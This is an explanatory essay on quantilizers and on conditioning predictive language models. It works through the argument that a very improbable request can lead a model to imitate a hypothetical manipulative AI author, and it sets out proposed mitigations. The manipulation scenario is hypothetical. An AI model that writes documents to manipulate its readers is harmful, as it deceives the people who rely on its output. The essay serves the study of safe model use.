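One response to the possible danger of extreme selection is to limit it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. This is conditioning on an event with p(E) = q.

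Its guarantee takes one line to prove. Let c(x) be the harm that action x would do, which is never negative and which the score may miss entirely. Conditioning multiplies the probability of each action in the top fraction by 1/q and removes the rest, so

E[c | top q] = (1/q) × Σ p(x) c(x) over the top fraction ≤ (1/q) × E[c].

Picking from the top fraction q of outputs raises the expected harm by a factor of at most 1/q, which is 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. The bound on a model's errors, ε/p(E), grows in the same way as E becomes less likely. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as before, so the same limit on expected harm holds with q = 1/n.

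The guarantee is useful only if harm is rare compared with q. Suppose one action in a million is disastrous. Picking from the top 1% then leads to disaster at most one time in 10,000, but picking from the top one in a million could lead to disaster every time if the disastrous actions have the highest scores. For example, the program that stops the timer makes up one program in 100,000, so picking from the top 1% returns it at most one time in 1,000, but picking from the top one in 100,000 may return it every time.

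*When to use quantilization* explains that quantilizing obtains the highest guaranteed performance for a given limit on harm when nobody knows where the hidden harm lies. In that situation, a strategy that makes some action far more likely than the trusted distribution does could be concentrating on the harmful one. A maximiser puts all its weight on a single action, so its possible harm has no limit. If the highest-scoring actions aren't much better than typical ones, imitating the trusted distribution is safer than quantilizing and performs nearly as well.

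A quantilizer's guarantee weakens with repeated use. Choosing from the top 10% ten times in a row can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. This matters when individually harmless steps add up to a harmful plan. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The trusted distribution is also hard to obtain. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where it would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected harm. Lowering q seems to improve performance while adding risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. A language model trained on human writing is a natural candidate, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers drawing 1/q answers from one and keeping the best. The essay is pessimistic about this approach because a thousand draws give only about ten bits of selection, and the more unusual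 the winning answer is, the less likely it is to come from the ordinary, well-meaning people who made the distribution trustworthy.

### Who would write such a document?

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the author of a text. They consider a future language model that predicts text almost perfectly and has no goals of its own, and ask what it would return if a user requested an improbably good document. Their argument has five main premises:

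1. To predict text well, the model has to represent the world that produces it, including the people and programs that write.
2. A user can condition the model only on observations. A prompt can specify that a paper claims to solve a problem and that experts praise it, but not that the solution works.
3. The less likely an observation is to come about in the ordinary way, the more probability shifts to unusual explanations.
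4. One such explanation is an advanced AI that wrote the document to manipulate its readers. The model needs no example of such an AI in its training data, only some belief that one could exist.
5. This AI could arrange nearly any observation it expected users to ask for, so the observation would be almost certain if the AI existed.

Let x be the probability that the observation comes about without a manipulative AI. If the premises hold, then by Bayes' rule, conditioning on the observation multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by 1/x. If the model initially puts those odds at 1 to 1 million, a request with x = 1 in 1,000 raises them to 1 to 1,000, and a request with x = 1 in 100 million raises them to 100 to 1. In the second case, the model would nearly always return its best guess at what the AI would write. This is correct as a prediction, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that the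 output could be dangerous even if the model is far less capable than the AI it imitates, as advice from a person doing their best to imitate such an AI would be.

They illustrate the premise about unusual explanations with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. To illustrate the gap between observations and facts, they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, referring to the research group ARC, it wrote an introduction promising a full solution. The added words made a claim of success more likely but did not make the model more likely to produce a real solution.

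The GPT-3.5 example also shows that a model will usually imitate a more ordinary author before it imitates a manipulative AI. People who wrongly believe they have solved a famous problem are far more common than people who have solved it, and so are writers of fiction and jokes. A user can rule these authors out by adding evidence to the request, such as detailed reviews or signed endorsements from experts. But each addition lowers x further, and by premise 5 a manipulative AI could satisfy all of them. A request specific enough to exclude these authors could therefore be improbable enough that the model imitates a manipulative AI instead.

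The essay *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* argues for expecting ordinary explanations. Conditioning ranks outcomes by how likely they are, not by how extreme, so a model asked for a lot of paperclips describes someone buying them from a shop. Both views follow from the principle that a rare event nearly always happens in its least unlikely way. They differ over whether ordinary routes to the requested document are still more likely than manipulation, which depends on the model's prior odds. Standard training barely constrains such small probabilities, so developers would struggle to know them.

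### Can the author foresee the request?

The weakest premise is probably that the AI could arrange whatever the user asks for. It would have to know the criteria in advance, without seeing the prompt. If it meets them with probability a, conditioning multiplies its odds by a/x instead of 1/x. In the example where x is 1 in 100 million, an a of 1/1,000 reduces the final odds of manipulation from 100:1 to 1:10. Hubinger and colleagues accept this point in a footnote.

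Adam Jermyn raised the objection in a comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* by James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger (2022), and suggested choosing the criteria at random. If there were ten equally good sets of criteria, the AI could guess which had been chosen at most a tenth of the time.

Lucassen replied that randomising gains less than it seems to. Suppose four mutually exclusive events would be equally useful and each has a probability of 1/8. If the user picks one at random, an AI that knows the list guesses it a quarter of the time, so its odds rise by a factor of (1/4)/(1/8) = 2. If the user instead asks for any one of the four, the AI can always comply, but the event now has a probability of 1/2, so the factor is again 2. Randomising is therefore no better than making a less specific request. Jermyn agreed, although Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before abandoning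 the idea. The reply assumes that the AI knows the list, so criteria it did not foresee would still protect the user, but a request for the solution to a famous problem is easy to foresee.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss several ways to make the request safer:

- The user can describe a world in which advanced AI is less likely, for example because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make chips. This lowers the chance that someone builds a manipulative AI later, but not the chance that one already exists.
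- Developers can train only on older data, from a time when an advanced AI was less plausible. The model then knows less.
- They can remove all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns to predict only human authors. But a manipulative AI could persuade people to write what it wants.
- The user can split a problem into many moderately unlikely requests and run them separately. Feeding one answer into the next request would defeat the purpose, because the improbabilities would multiply.
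- The user can demand a proof that a computer can check. The author's motives then matter much less, but few useful documents take this form.

Lucassen and Hubinger's most practical advice is to request less impressive results. A user can make increasingly improbable requests, measure the quality of the answers and stop when it no longer improves, since going further adds risk without a better answer. They also propose an absolute limit. The user should never condition on an event whose probability is below the odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds of succeeding some other way. If those odds are one to 1,000 and one to four, the limit is one in 4,000.

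Later work has focused on whether the predictor itself would be safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that serious harm would require many coordinated departures from correct Bayesian prediction. Predictors that depart this way are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so training is unlikely to produce one unless something drives it in that direction. This argument is about a predictor's mistakes, but in Hubinger and colleagues' scenario the danger comes from correctly predicting an author the user should not have asked for.
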